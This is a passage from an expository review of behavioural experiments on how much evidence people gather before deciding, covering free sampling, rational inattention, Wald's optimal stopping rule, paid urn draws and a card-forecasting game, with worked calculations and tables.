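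Hertwig and Pleskac tested the idea by asking the Michigan students to rate the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 6. The median rating was 3 with the true odds, 2 after sampling and 1 with a partner's odds. Among the samplers, the median was 2 for those who made 12 draws or fewer and 3 for those who made more. Small samples seem to make choices feel easier, but this doesn't show that people stopped because the choice felt easy. People who find a choice hard may draw more for that reason.

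Mehlhorn, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2013), in *Observed Variability and Values Matter*, ran a more direct test by varying the true difference between the options. With a larger difference, samples identified the better option more often, yet people searched just as much and chose the same way. That counts against the idea that people stop because the options look far apart. In a separate data set, Mehlhorn and colleagues found that the median total was 14 draws for people who had seen both outcomes of a gamble within their first eight, and 16 for those who had seen only one. Every problem offered a sure sum against a gamble with two outcomes, so participants may have learned to look for the second outcome and stop once they had found it.

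The figure of 81% also depends on the gambles, and small samples become dangerous when rare outcomes are very large. For the choice between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, seven draws lead a person who compares averages to the better option only 52% of the time. The expected values differ by just 0.2 points, so a small sample is still reasonable. If the choice were between a 10% chance of losing 320 and a sure loss of 3, almost half of those who drew seven times would see no loss and take the gamble, losing 29 points more on average than if they had accepted the sure loss.

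### Odds hidden behind clicks

The way people look up information can also change their choices when a click reveals the exact odds. Mittone and Papi (2023), in *Do Losses Matter?*, gave 181 students in Trento nine choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Every gamble had an expected value of 6 points, so a risk-neutral person would have been indifferent. For example, one safer gamble paid 7.60 with an 80% chance and otherwise lost 0.40, while a riskier one paid 35 with a 20% chance and otherwise lost 1.25.

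One group saw the outcomes and odds of both gambles at once. A second group clicked on a gamble to see all its outcomes and odds. The third clicked on an outcome to compare the gains of both gambles, or the losses of both, but never saw gains and losses together. The first two groups chose the riskier gamble 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the third.

Mittone and Papi had predicted that comparing across gambles would make people take more risk, as it had in an earlier study with gains only. They suspected that the losses had caused the opposite result, so they repeated the experiment with 129 new students and added 2 points to every outcome, which turned all the losses into small gains. People who compared across gambles now made risky choices 37% of the time, against 28% for those who looked at one gamble at a time and 34% for those who saw everything. The rise from 22% in the first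 experiment to 37% is clear, but the differences between the groups in the second experiment are weak, and the one between 37% and 34% is not statistically significant.

Mittone and Papi suggest that looking at one outcome at a time draws attention to the high prize and so raises the reference point. In the second experiment, small gains would then have felt like losses, leading people to take more risk. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it separately. A firmer practical lesson is that an experiment using a particular screen layout to measure risk aversion may also measure the effect of the layout.

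### When the price is mental effort

In another kind of experiment, participants can see all the evidence and need only make the effort to take it in. In a typical task, they see 100 red and blue balls on a screen. They know that either 49 or 51 are red, with equal probability, and they win a prize for correctly saying which. They could count the balls, but counting is tedious, and many make a rough judgement instead. The theory of rational inattention holds that people choose the amount of attention that maximises the value of their decisions minus the disutility of attention.

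Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which behaviour the theory rules out. For example, no cost of attention can explain somebody being right 80% of the time when the prize is $5 but only 70% of the time when it is $20. Their expected winnings over the two tasks are $4 + $14 = $18. If they had swapped their levels of attention between the tasks, they would have expected $3.50 + $16 = $19.50 for the same total effort. Caplin and Dean found that in simple cases people adjusted their attention to the incentives.

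Economists often add a specific assumption about the cost, namely that it is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. With two equally likely states, a prize b for a correct answer and a cost parameter k, the best accuracy p satisfies:

p / (1 − p) = exp(b / k)

A person who is right 75% of the time for a $5 reward has odds of 3 to 1. The assumption implies that their odds rise to 9 to 1 (90% accuracy) for $10 and 81 to 1 (almost 99%) for $20. It also implies that telling 49 red balls from 51 takes no more effort than telling 10 from 90.

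Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people paid more attention when the reward for it was higher, as the general theory predicts. The entropy formula for the cost of attention did not fit the data. A better fit needed a cost function that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others. The results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward, but an experimenter cannot calculate the cost of attention from a standard formula.

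### When few draws are the right number

An unseen cost of effort can make a small sample optimal even if the draws are free. In Hertwig and Pleskac's experiment a point was worth 1 cent, and each outcome stayed on the screen for one second. Suppose that the gambles resemble those in their simulation, and that each avoided mistake is worth the average difference of 15.2 points. The gain from further draws is then worth roughly the following:

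| Draws from each gamble | Rise in the chance of choosing the better one | Extra draws in all | Gain in expected payoff | Gain per hour of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 | 18 points | 8 | 2.7 cents | about $12 |
| From 5 to 7 | 3 points | 4 | 0.5 cents | about $4 |
| From 10 to 20 | 2 points | 20 | 0.3 cents | about $0.55 |

A person who values an hour at $10 should stop after about five draws from each gamble. The median student in the experiment made six. This is close to the best policy at that value of time, although someone who counted only the payoff would keep drawing and call it undersampling. The figures are rough, and the last is probably too high, because the mistakes that remain after ten draws mostly involve nearly equal gambles. A real draw also takes longer than a second.

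Other evidence suggests that people do make some such trade-off. Hertwig and Pleskac cite an experiment in which payoffs ten times as large raised the median number of draws from 11 to 33. But we cannot tell from the calculation whether people stop at the right point, since a different value of time would justify a different number of draws. Wulff and colleagues note that the best sample size depends on how burdensome a draw feels, the value of a correct choice and what the person expected before starting, none of which the experimenter observes directly. Experimenters who use free sampling can therefore establish that people gather little evidence, but not that they gather too little. To test for that, experimenters charge money for each draw, so that they know at least part of its cost.

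## Buying evidence one piece at a time

An experimenter who sets the price of a ball and the prize for a correct guess can calculate when a person should stop buying. People buy fewer balls when the price rises, but they cut back too little. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, students bought less than half the most profitable number of balls when the price was low and about four times the most profitable number when it was high.

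### The stopping rule

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory in 1945. Take the earlier urn task, where one urn has 60% black balls, the other has 40%, and a correct guess pays $20. The person can now buy balls for 50 cents each, one at a time, and each ball goes back into the urn. A black ball multiplies the odds on the mostly black urn by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a white ball divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, meaning the number of balls of one colour minus the number of the other:

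odds on the leading colour's urn = 1.5^lead

Twelve black balls and ten white ones give the same evidence as two black balls and no white ones. A person in either position faces the same choice from then on, because money already spent makes no difference. The best policy is to keep buying draws until one colour leads by a fixed number, then guess. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average.

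The best lead is the one that earns the most on average after subtracting the cost of the balls. At a lead of two, the odds are 2.25 to 1, so the guess is right 69.2% of the time and wins $13.85 on average. Each ball moves the lead towards the true colour by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When the person stops, the lead is two towards the true colour 69.2% of the time and two towards the other colour the rest of the time, which averages 0.77 towards the true colour. Stopping therefore takes an average of 0.77 / 0.2 = 3.85 balls, which cost $1.92, so stopping at a lead of two earns about $11.92. The table shows the same calculation for other leads and prices, with no limit on the number of balls.

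| Lead at which the person stops | Chance of being right | Average number of balls | Payoff at 10¢ a ball | Payoff at 50¢ | Payoff at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.0 | $11.90 | $11.50 | $11.00 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 3.8 | $13.46 | $11.92 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 8.1 | $14.61 | $11.36 | $7.29 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 13.4 | $15.36 | $10.00 | $3.30 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 19.2 | $15.75 | $8.08 | −$1.51 |
| 6 | 91.9% | 25.2 | $15.87 | $5.81 | −$6.77 |
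| 7 | 94.5% | 31.1 | $15.78 | $3.33 | −$12.24 |

The best lead at which to stop is six balls when each ball costs 10 cents, two at 50 cents and one at $1. Being able to stop at any time has value in itself. A person who had to fix the number of 50-cent balls in advance would do best to buy one, for an expected payoff of $11.50.

Following the rule requires some planning. After one black ball, a second ball cannot change the guess by itself, since a white one would only produce a tie. But it is worth buying at 50 cents, because the buyer can then buy more balls, which might change the guess.

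### What 162 students bought

Descamps, Massoni and Page, in *Learning to hesitate*, a 2019 working paper, gave this task to 162 students at an Australian university. Each student played 80 rounds, with the price of a ball fixed throughout at 10 cents, 50 cents or $1 (in Australian dollars). In every round they had $10 to spend on balls and kept what they did not spend. The computer drew a ball every two seconds until the student stopped it, while the screen showed past draws. Students learned after each round whether they had guessed correctly, and at the end the computer picked one round to pay.

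| Price of a ball | Balls drawn | Benchmark | Lead when stopping | Payoff | Benchmark payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢ | 9.4 | 19.1 | 2.85 | $13.61 | $15.65 |
| 50¢ | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.27 | $10.15 | $11.42 |
| $1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1.74 | $7.96 | $10.47 |

The figures are averages, and the benchmarks come from Descamps and colleagues. Students lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. They stopped at exactly the right moment in only 6.8% of rounds, and within one ball of it in 23.5%. In about 4% of rounds they made a dominated choice, naming the urn that was less likely given the balls they had seen. Descamps and colleagues left those rounds out of the analysis.

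The benchmark for 10-cent balls assumes that the best lead is five, but the direct calculation gives six. The limit of 100 balls does not explain the difference, because a person aiming for a lead of six would need more than 100 balls in fewer than 1% of rounds. The error changes the payoff by only 12 cents a round, and correcting it makes the undersampling larger. The benchmark payoffs are also too low at all three prices. Compared with the directly calculated payoffs of $15.87, $11.92 and $11.00, the students lost 14%, 15% and 28%.

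When each ball cost $1, the students earned about $2 less on average than the $10 they could have expected from guessing without drawing any balls. At 50 cents a ball, they averaged only 15 cents more than they would have by guessing.

When the price rose tenfold, students' average lead fell only from 2.85 to 1.74, while the best lead fell from six to one. A good explanation has to account for this weak response, because it led students to buy too little evidence at the low price and too much at the high price.

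Practice helped when balls were expensive. Over the 80 rounds, students who paid 50 cents or $1 gradually drew fewer balls, and by the end those who paid $1 were about one ball away from the best average. They still drew too many in the last 20 rounds. Students who paid 10 cents did not improve. The difference may be because overspending is easy to see, since money comes off the $10 every two seconds. The only sign of stopping too early is a somewhat larger share of wrong guesses, which is hard to notice when even the best policy is wrong 8% of the time.

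Students may also have stopped buying 10-cent balls early because they were bored. A student who held out for a lead of six would have drawn about 16 more of these balls per round than the average student did, which takes 32 seconds. The extra expected payoff was $2.26, but each round had only a 1-in-80 chance of being paid, so the wait was worth less than 3 cents, or about $3 an hour. Boredom cannot explain why students bought too many expensive balls, however, since those took time as well.

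### Gains and losses

Descamps and colleagues told half of the students that a correct guess would win them $20. They told the others that they already had $20 and would keep it if they guessed correctly. The two groups bought similar amounts of evidence, although the second should have bought more if losses count for more than gains. On average they drew 9.2 and 9.5 balls at 10 cents, 6.3 and 6.8 at 50 cents, and 4.6 and 3.8 at $1, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

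This is weak evidence against loss aversion, because people may also feel the price of a ball as a loss. If loss aversion doubles the weight of both the $20 and the price, the best lead does not change.

Loss aversion could also apply only to the price. A 10-cent ball would then feel like a 20-cent one, the best lead would be four, and students would draw about 13 balls, which is closer to the number they actually drew. But a 50-cent ball would feel like a $1 ball, and students would buy just one, whereas they bought more than six. Loss aversion of this kind explains why students bought too few balls at 10 cents, but makes it harder to explain why they bought too many at 50 cents.

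### Does risk aversion raise the demand for evidence?

Caution can lead people to buy either more evidence or less. Evidence reduces the risk of a wrong guess, but people pay for it whether the guess is right or wrong, and spending the money hurts most when the guess is wrong.

Suppose a person has logarithmic utility and considers only the money in the experiment, so they end up with about $30 if they are right and $10 if they are wrong. Raising the chance of being right by one percentage point is always worth 20 cents to a risk-neutral person, but to this person it is worth about 16 cents when the chance is 50% and about 27 cents when it is 90%. Evidence works like insurance for somebody who will probably win, because they can pay for it out of their winnings, whereas somebody with an even chance of losing is more likely to have to pay for it on top of a loss.

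Greater risk aversion does not always raise demand for evidence, even at 90%. With the utility function −1/x, which is more risk-averse than the logarithm, the same percentage point is worth 33 cents, but with still stronger risk aversion its value falls again. At the extreme, a person who cares only about the worst outcome buys no balls, because no number of them rules out a wrong guess and each one leaves the person with less money after a wrong guess.

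Moderate risk aversion therefore predicts the opposite of what the students did. It makes evidence more attractive when balls are cheap and the person should be fairly sure before stopping, and less attractive at $1, when the person decides at odds close to even.

Descamps and colleagues also found that the effect of risk aversion does not always go in one direction, though the shape was different. In their simulations, people drew fewer balls as they went from risk seeking to moderately risk averse, then more as they became very risk averse. This result depends on how they set up the simulation. They converted the $20 prize into utility, which makes it 8.9 units for someone with square-root utility, but appear to have compared those units with draws still priced in dollars. The prize may therefore look small partly because of the units.

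They have better evidence from the Holt-Laury menu, which measured each student's risk attitude and showed no difference between the three price groups. Risk-neutral students stopped at the right moment in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 6.3% for risk-averse students and 8.3% for risk-seeking ones. Differences in risk attitude therefore cannot explain why one group bought too little and the others too much.

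### Regret, habits and short-sighted planning

A person whose lead has slipped from two back to zero may refuse to stop until it returns to two. This kind of regret makes people draw more, so it could explain the oversampling. Descamps and colleagues estimated how strong the regret would have to be to fit each student's choices. On a scale where 0 means no regret, the average was 0.01 when a ball cost 10 cents, 0.06 at 50 cents and 0.09 at $1. Since a student's proneness to regret should not depend on the price of a ball, they concluded that the estimates probably reflected other factors missing from the model.

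No student bought the same number of balls in all 80 rounds, and for three-quarters of them the number bought in one round did not significantly predict the number in the next. This rules out a habit of buying a fixed number of balls, but not a habit of stopping at a fixed lead. A student who always stopped at a lead of two would also buy a different number each round, anything from two upwards, and would buy too few at 10 cents, the right number at 50 cents and too many at $1. The average lead changed with the price, so the data do not fit a single fixed lead for everybody, but they would fit a habitual lead adjusted a little for the price.

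Short-sighted planning is a third possible explanation. In a 2006 experiment on a different search task, Xavier Gabaix and colleagues found that people partly behaved as if each step were the last one they could take. Somebody who thought this way in the urn task would buy exactly one ball at any of the three prices, because a second ball by itself cannot change the guess. The students bought between four and nine balls on average, so they were either looking further ahead or reasoning in some other way.

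### Confirmation bias

Descamps and colleagues favoured confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, as an explanation. In their model, each ball of the leading colour counts as α balls, where α is at least 1, and each ball of the other colour counts as one. There is no bias when the colours are level.

With α = 1.8, about the estimated average, a person who has seen one black ball correctly thinks that the mostly black urn is 60% likely. After two black balls they think it is 81% likely, when the true figure is 69%, and after three they think it is 90% likely, when the true figure is 77%. When balls cost 10 cents, this person soon feels almost certain and stops too early. At $1, the same bias makes a second ball seem worth buying. A black one seems to raise the chance of being right from 60% to 81%, while a white one returns it to 50%. The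 person therefore thinks the second ball adds about $1.24 to the expected payoff, although by itself it adds nothing. One bias can thus produce undersampling at a low price and oversampling at a high one, and none of the other explanations accounted for both.

To test the idea, Descamps and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 3 for each student and kept the one that best matched that student's stopping times. With these values, 61% of decisions at 10 cents, 72% at 50 cents and 91% at $1 were within one ball of the best choice for somebody with such beliefs. Without the bias, the shares were 13%, 23.5% and 34.8%. The average α was similar in the three groups (1.91, 1.71 and 1.80).

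The improvement is large, but letting a parameter vary between students will always improve the fit. Descamps and colleagues fitted each student's α to the same decisions it was used to explain, and did not test whether it predicted later rounds. The bias also does little to predict exactly when students stopped. Predictions based on it matched 17%, 16% and 24% of decisions at the three prices. Predictions based on risk attitudes, which they had measured separately with the Holt-Laury menu and not fitted to the draws, matched 14%, 18% and 24%.

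α may also vary with price. The medians were 1.96, 1.40 and 1.28, so the typical student's estimated bias fell as balls became more expensive. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with about 54 students in each, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Above all, nobody asked the students how likely they thought each urn was. The model infers their beliefs from when they stopped buying balls, so anything else that made them stop at those points would look like bias.

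Descamps and colleagues later changed their explanation. The published version, *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021), attributes the pattern to "Fechner cognitive errors". In a Fechner model, people compare the values of two options with some random error, so they often choose wrongly when the values are close and seldom when they are far apart.

### Buying evidence with the odds on display

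A more direct way to test whether misread evidence is to blame is to show people the correct probabilities. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, showed Princeton students the probability of each of two states on a bar that moved as evidence came in. A correct guess paid $2, and watching cost 40 cents a minute. At these rates, a risk-neutral person should stop when one state is 81% likely, which takes 39 seconds on average.

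The 34 students who decided alone stopped at 77% on average, after about 34 seconds. This is close to the best policy, but the longer they had waited, the less certainty they required. A minute of waiting had about the same effect on the decision to stop as 4.5 percentage points of extra certainty. Some students kept waiting at a probability of 80% and later stopped at close to 50%. The correct standard does not fall over time, because waiting costs the same and is as informative in the second minute as in the first.

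Another 31 students had to choose in advance how long to watch. The best choice was 30 seconds, but they chose 42 on average. With the same prize, the same cost and no probabilities to work out, people bought slightly too little evidence when they could stop at any time and far too much when they had to commit in advance. Neither error can come from confirmation bias in reading the evidence. But both cost little money. Watching for the average 42 seconds instead of 30 lowers the expected payoff by only about 1 cent out of $1.25.

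In their online appendix (2024), Reshidi and colleagues report that students' measured risk aversion did not help explain when they stopped collecting evidence. Students also stopped at a probability about 2 percentage points lower after guessing correctly in the previous round, although that round carried no information about the next. The published article, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), focuses on individuals and groups of three. Groups that decided by majority vote were faster and less accurate than individuals deciding alone.

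The experiment used only one price, so it cannot show whether displaying the probabilities would remove the pattern Descamps and colleagues found. But it does show that people can buy both too much and too little evidence without misreading any of it.

### Is the pattern general?

In 1965, the psychologist Ward Edwards adapted the theory of optimal stopping for psychological experiments. The next year, Amos Tversky and Edwards asked people to predict which of two lights would come on. In each trial, a person could either watch the lights or make a prediction for money without seeing the result, so looking meant giving up a chance to win. People looked far more often than they should have.

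In their review *Active information sampling in health and disease*, Attaallah, Petitet and Husain (2025) found that people tend to oversample when evidence has an explicit cost, especially a high one, and to undersample when it is cheap or free. Their evidence includes a 2016 experiment in which Mordechai Juni, Todd Gureckis and Laurence Maloney sold people clues to the position of a hidden target on a screen. The samplers in the previous section, who took about seven free draws from each gamble, fit the finding about free evidence, though a small sample may have been sensible in their case.

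The pattern also appears when the same people face both prices. In *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* (Attaallah, Petitet and colleagues, 2022), participants looked for a hidden circle by touching a screen, and each touch cost 1 or 5 credits. The 27 healthy participants, whose average age was 62, touched the screen too often at 5 credits and too seldom at 1. Participants who worried about their memory but had normal test scores touched it more often at both prices, so they were further from the best policy at 5 credits and closer to it at 1. Doing well at one price may reflect a general liking for evidence rather than good judgement. *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty* also reports that both patients and healthy people sampled too much when the price was high.

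People also respond weakly to changing conditions when they are searching for an option rather than buying evidence. In *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, participants looked through a series of options and had to decide when to accept one. They looked at nearly the same number under every payment scheme, although the best number changed with the scheme. Whether they looked at too few therefore depended largely on the best number for the scheme.

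The losses are sometimes small. According to *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, participants who bought evidence at various prices earned 94% of the maximum expected payoff on average. They did worse when evidence was expensive or weak, and much worse when it was both. The $1 balls from the 60/40 urns were both expensive and weak evidence, which may be why students lost so much on them.

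### How much random error can explain

Random mistakes do not cancel out when the best number of balls is close to the lowest possible number. When the best number is one, a person can buy at most one ball too few but can buy many more than needed. When it is about 25, there are many chances to stop too early. Random mistakes could therefore make people buy too many balls on average when the best number is low and too few when it is high, even if they have no general tendency to buy too much or too little.

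A small, steady rate of error is enough to explain the undersampling with the 10-cent balls. If a person aims for a lead of six but has a 5% chance of stopping by mistake before each ball, the average number of balls falls from 25 to about 12. With a 7.5% chance, it falls to about 9.3, almost exactly the students' average. Boredom would add to the undersampling.

At $1, the same kind of error, made separately at each ball, can push the average number of balls bought in the right direction, but not far enough. The students bought 4.2 balls on average. Someone who makes such errors but is right at least half of the time cannot buy more than about 2.3 on average. A person reaches that maximum by always buying a ball when the colours are level, which is the right choice, and otherwise tossing a coin to decide whether to stop.

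Mistakes that last for a whole round explain the students' purchases better. A person who picks a lead of one, two or three at random before each round buys about 3.7 balls on average under the $10 limit, which is much closer to what students bought. But this amounts to assuming that people do not know which lead is best and often choose one that is too large. The design may also have contributed to the oversampling, because the computer kept buying a ball every two seconds until the student acted. A student who hesitated therefore paid for more evidence without deciding to. However, participants in the touch-screen experiment also oversampled, even though they had to request each clue.

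People may therefore undersample cheap evidence largely because of error, impatience and the number of draws needed, without any special bias. Their oversampling of expensive evidence is harder to explain. Students charged $1 a ball kept buying even though this left them worse off than guessing blind. They did so less as they gained experience, which suggests that at first they misjudged what a ball was worth. Confirmation bias may have caused this misjudgement, but Descamps and colleagues' data cannot distinguish it from a simple failure to work out the value of a weak signal.

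## Spending a fixed budget on many rough judgements or a few reliable ones

The students who bought balls from the urns paid money for each one, but gathering evidence can also leave a person less time or money for other judgements. A detective who spends a month on one case closes fewer cases that year. The volume-reliability trade-off is the choice, under a fixed budget, between making many judgements on little evidence each and making few on much evidence each. When students faced this choice for money, most gathered more evidence per judgement than maximises expected value, and practice and advice did little to change that.

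### The card game

Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, designed a forecasting game and had 400 students at Florida State University play it. The player sees 15 cards face down on a screen, each equally likely to be red or green, and has to guess which colour is in the majority. Before guessing, the player chooses how many cards to turn over, from 5 to 15, and the computer reveals them all at once.

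A student can turn over 100 cards in a block. Someone who turns 5 at a time makes 20 forecasts, while someone who always wants to see all 15 makes about seven. The score is the number of right forecasts minus the number of wrong ones, and each point is worth $1.50. Every student played four blocks, and the computer picked one of the four for payment. About half the students later competed for different rates of pay, but everyone played the first block under these rules. Students were asked to imagine they were financial analysts whose employer rewarded correct forecasts and punished wrong ones.

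### Why five cards are enough

Five cards can split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, which happens 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the time. After a 3–2 split, the leading colour has the overall majority if at least five of the ten hidden cards match it, and the chance of that is 62.3%. After a 4–1 split four matching cards are enough (82.8%), and after 5–0 three are enough (94.5%). The chance that a five-card forecast is right is therefore:

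0.625 × 0.623 + 0.3125 × 0.828 + 0.0625 × 0.945 ≈ 0.707

A forecast that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is 0.41 points for five cards. A player who turns n cards every time makes 100/n forecasts, so:

average score = (100 / n) × (2p − 1)

The table applies this formula to every odd number of cards, ignoring that the number of forecasts must be whole. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically are from their average.

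| Cards per forecast | Chance of being right | Forecasts per block | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.7% | 20 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 75.0% | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 79.3% | 11.1 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 83.9% | 9.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 89.5% | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |

Turning all 15 cards for one forecast earns one point for certain, while three forecasts with five cards each use the same number of cards and earn 1.24 points on average. Brookins and colleagues checked the ways of dividing up any number of remaining cards and found that a risk-neutral player should always make as many forecasts as possible. The same reasoning would favour fewer than five cards per forecast if the rules allowed it. With one card per forecast, players would be right 60.5% of the time and score about 21 points from 100 forecasts.

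The table omits even numbers of cards because the extra card never improves the guess. Like the second ball in the urn task, a sixth card can at most produce a tie, so six cards give the same 70.7% accuracy as five, eight the same as seven, and so on.

### What the students did

In the first block, students made about 13 forecasts on average instead of 20, turning a little more than seven cards at a time. Their average score was 6.1 points, or about $9.10. Turning five cards each time and following the majority would have earned $12.40 on average. They lost about 1.5 points of the 2.2-point shortfall by turning too many cards and the other 0.7 by guessing against the majority they could see.

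A student who wanted to avoid risk could also have done better than the average student. Turning all 15 cards six times earns six points for certain. Using the remaining ten cards for two five-card forecasts raises the average score to 6.8, and the final score cannot fall below four.

Across all four blocks, the students also turned an even number of cards in 33.3% of their forecasts. The rules can force a player to do this once, at the end of a block, but students did it about four times per block. If they had picked numbers from 5 to 15 at random, 45% would have been even. The four wasted cards cost at most about 50 cents a block, so the mistake matters mainly as a sign that many students did not work out what an extra card adds.

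As with the $1 balls, the best number of cards to turn per forecast is the lowest allowed, so random mistakes alone would push the average up. But if mistakes were the whole explanation, the average should have fallen with practice. It rose among the 45 students who never competed and never learned what anyone else did. They averaged 13.1 forecasts in each of the first two blocks, 11.4 in the third and 11.0 in the fourth, by which point they were turning about nine cards per forecast. Their choices did become slightly less wasteful, as the share of even numbers of cards fell from 38.4% in the first block to 30.3% in the last.

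This is hard to notice while playing. Turning seven cards instead of five lowers the score by 1.15 points on average, which is worth $1.72, or 43 cents after allowing for the one-in-four chance that the block counts. The score on a single block varies by much more than 1.15 points. If one person plays a block with five cards per forecast and another plays it with seven, the five-card player scores higher about half the time, lower about a third of the time, and ties otherwise.

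Students may also have learned the wrong lesson from luck. Brookins and colleagues measured luck as the difference between a student's score and the expected score for the number of cards they had turned. For each point of good luck in the first block, students made about 0.28 more forecasts in the second, and for each point of bad luck about 0.28 fewer. Luck has more effect on players who turn few cards because their scores vary more. If they do badly, they can easily turn more cards next time, but if they do well, they have little room to turn fewer. Reacting to luck therefore tends to make people gather more evidence.

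### Guessing against the visible majority

When the cards they had turned were not tied, students named the minority colour 18.5% of the time. This is a dominated choice, like naming the less likely urn. Only eight of the 400 students never made it, and 41% made it at least ten times. The rate fell only slightly with practice, from 19.0% in the first block to 17.6% in the last.

Brookins and colleagues attribute these guesses to probability matching, which psychologists have studied since William Estes's work in 1950. In the classic task, people predict which of two lights will come on next. If the red light comes on 70% of the time, a person who always predicts red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict red about 70% of the time and green about 30%, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler have suggested that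 these people are looking for patterns in the sequence, which would be a sensible habit where patterns exist.

In the card game, a person who matched probabilities exactly would guess red 60% of the time after seeing three red cards and two green ones, and 80% after seeing four red and one green. The students' guesses fell between exact matching and the best rule. They nearly always followed the majority when one colour led by six or more, but often went against it when the lead was small. Random error of the kind in a Fechner model would produce much the same pattern, and a similar model of errors is consistent with the guesses. The data therefore cannot show whether the students were matching on purpose.

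These bad guesses do not explain why students turned too many cards. The guesses lowered scores by about 0.7 points however many forecasts a student made, so turning more cards did not reduce the loss. First-block scores still rose with the number of forecasts, so turning fewer cards would have raised scores even with these guesses.

### Can caution explain seven cards?

The obvious defence of the students is that turning more cards makes the score steadier. Brookins and colleagues tested this with a utility function whose parameter α measures how cautious a person is about money:

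u(x) = (1 − exp(−α × x)) / α

The best steady strategy is still to turn five cards when α = 0.1, but it is fifteen when α = 0.5. A person with α = 0.1 would sell the coin-flip ticket, which pays $20 or nothing, for about $5.70, and a person with α = 0.5 would sell it for about $1.40. The best strategy switches from five cards to fifteen at about α = 0.125, which corresponds to a selling price of $4.90. So even someone who would sell the ticket for half its expected value, or $5, should turn about as few cards as possible.

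A further calculation, which does not come from Brookins and colleagues, shows that even a cautious person has no reason to turn a steady 6 cards, or any steady number from 8 to 14. Like the table, it ignores the need for whole numbers of forecasts. Turning 8 to 14 cards gives a lower average score than turning 15, and a more variable one, and 6 cards compare with 7 in the same way. That leaves 5, 7 and 15 as the possible best numbers.

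Suppose that a person values a strategy at its average score minus λ times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This is a common approximation for risk-averse preferences. The three strategies are then worth:

- five cards: 8.29 − 16.6λ
- seven cards: 7.14 − 10.7λ
- fifteen cards: 6.67

Seven cards are better than five only if λ is above about 0.20, and better than fifteen only if λ is below about 0.04, so no value of λ makes seven the best number. A person should turn five cards if λ is below about 0.10 and fifteen if it is above.

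Loss aversion leads to the same two extremes. Turning five cards is best if a wrong forecast hurts up to 1.28 times as much as a right one pleases, and turning fifteen is best if it hurts more than that. At the average estimate of loss aversion, 1.96, people who feel each wrong forecast as a separate loss would turn every card.

Players can also change the number of cards from one forecast to the next, so an average of seven could come from a sensible mixture. A moderately cautious player could spend the 100 cards on 14 forecasts by turning all 15 cards three times and five cards eleven times. This scores 7.6 on average with a standard deviation of 3.0. Splitting the cards almost evenly, with seven cards in thirteen forecasts and nine in the other, gives a lower average of 7.1 and a higher standard deviation of 3.2. Some students may have mixed like this, but the many even numbers of cards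 show that a large share of choices were not part of such a plan.

The students' measured attitudes to risk support the same conclusion. Before the game, each student chose between a gamble with an even chance of $2 and each of 20 sure sums from $0.10 to $2.00. A second list offered the same prize with unknown odds. Together, the two measures of caution explained only 1% of the variation in how many forecasts students made in the first block. More cautious students made slightly fewer forecasts, but this could be due to chance.

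The students were not cautious on average either. They took the sure sum in about 8.6 of the 20 rows, whereas a risk-neutral person would take it in 10 or 11, so the average student valued a gamble with an expected value of $1 at a little more than $1. One price list over $2 is a noisy measure, and the noise could hide a real link between risk aversion and turning extra cards. Still, because the group showed no risk aversion in this task, risk aversion is unlikely to be the main reason they turned extra cards in the next.

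### When the budget is time

In a series of experiments reported in *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in sample-based decisions*, Fiedler, McCaughey and colleagues (2021), psychologists at Heidelberg University, gave people a fixed budget of time. Players repeatedly picked the better of two investment funds until the time ran out. While a player held down the space bar, two arrows per second appeared on the screen, alternating between the funds. Each arrow showed whether the fund had risen or fallen on one past day. The player released the bar to stop and choose, winning a point for the better fund and losing one for the worse. The funds' chances of rising on a given day differed by 10, 20 or 40 percentage points.

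As with the cards, extra evidence adds less and less. If one fund rises 60% of the time and the other 40%, watching six arrows per fund identifies the better one 75% of the time, and watching twelve does so 83% of the time. Doubling the watching time raises the average gain per choice by about a third, from 0.50 to 0.66 points.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested psychology students, economics students, patients with depression and other psychiatric patients. The four groups watched an average of 6.6 to 7.9 arrows per fund, and in each group the people who watched the fewest tended to earn the most.

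A second experiment added feedback after every choice and a running balance. The players who could watch as long as they liked now took 8.9 arrows per fund, chose correctly about 80% of the time and earned 45 points in 12 minutes. A player who stopped at the first pair of arrows in which one fund rose and the other fell, and picked the fund that rose, would take an average of 2.3 arrows per fund and be right about 75% of the time. Allowing two seconds for each choice and its feedback, that player would earn roughly 80 points.

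Fiedler and colleagues estimated a larger loss, with these players earning only 39% of what they could have. Their benchmark seems to omit the one second that feedback stayed on the screen, so the true share is probably a little over half. Either way, the loss is much larger than in the card game. Risk aversion cannot justify it, because the faster player's score has a standard deviation of about 11 points and would almost always beat 45.

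### Help that did not help much

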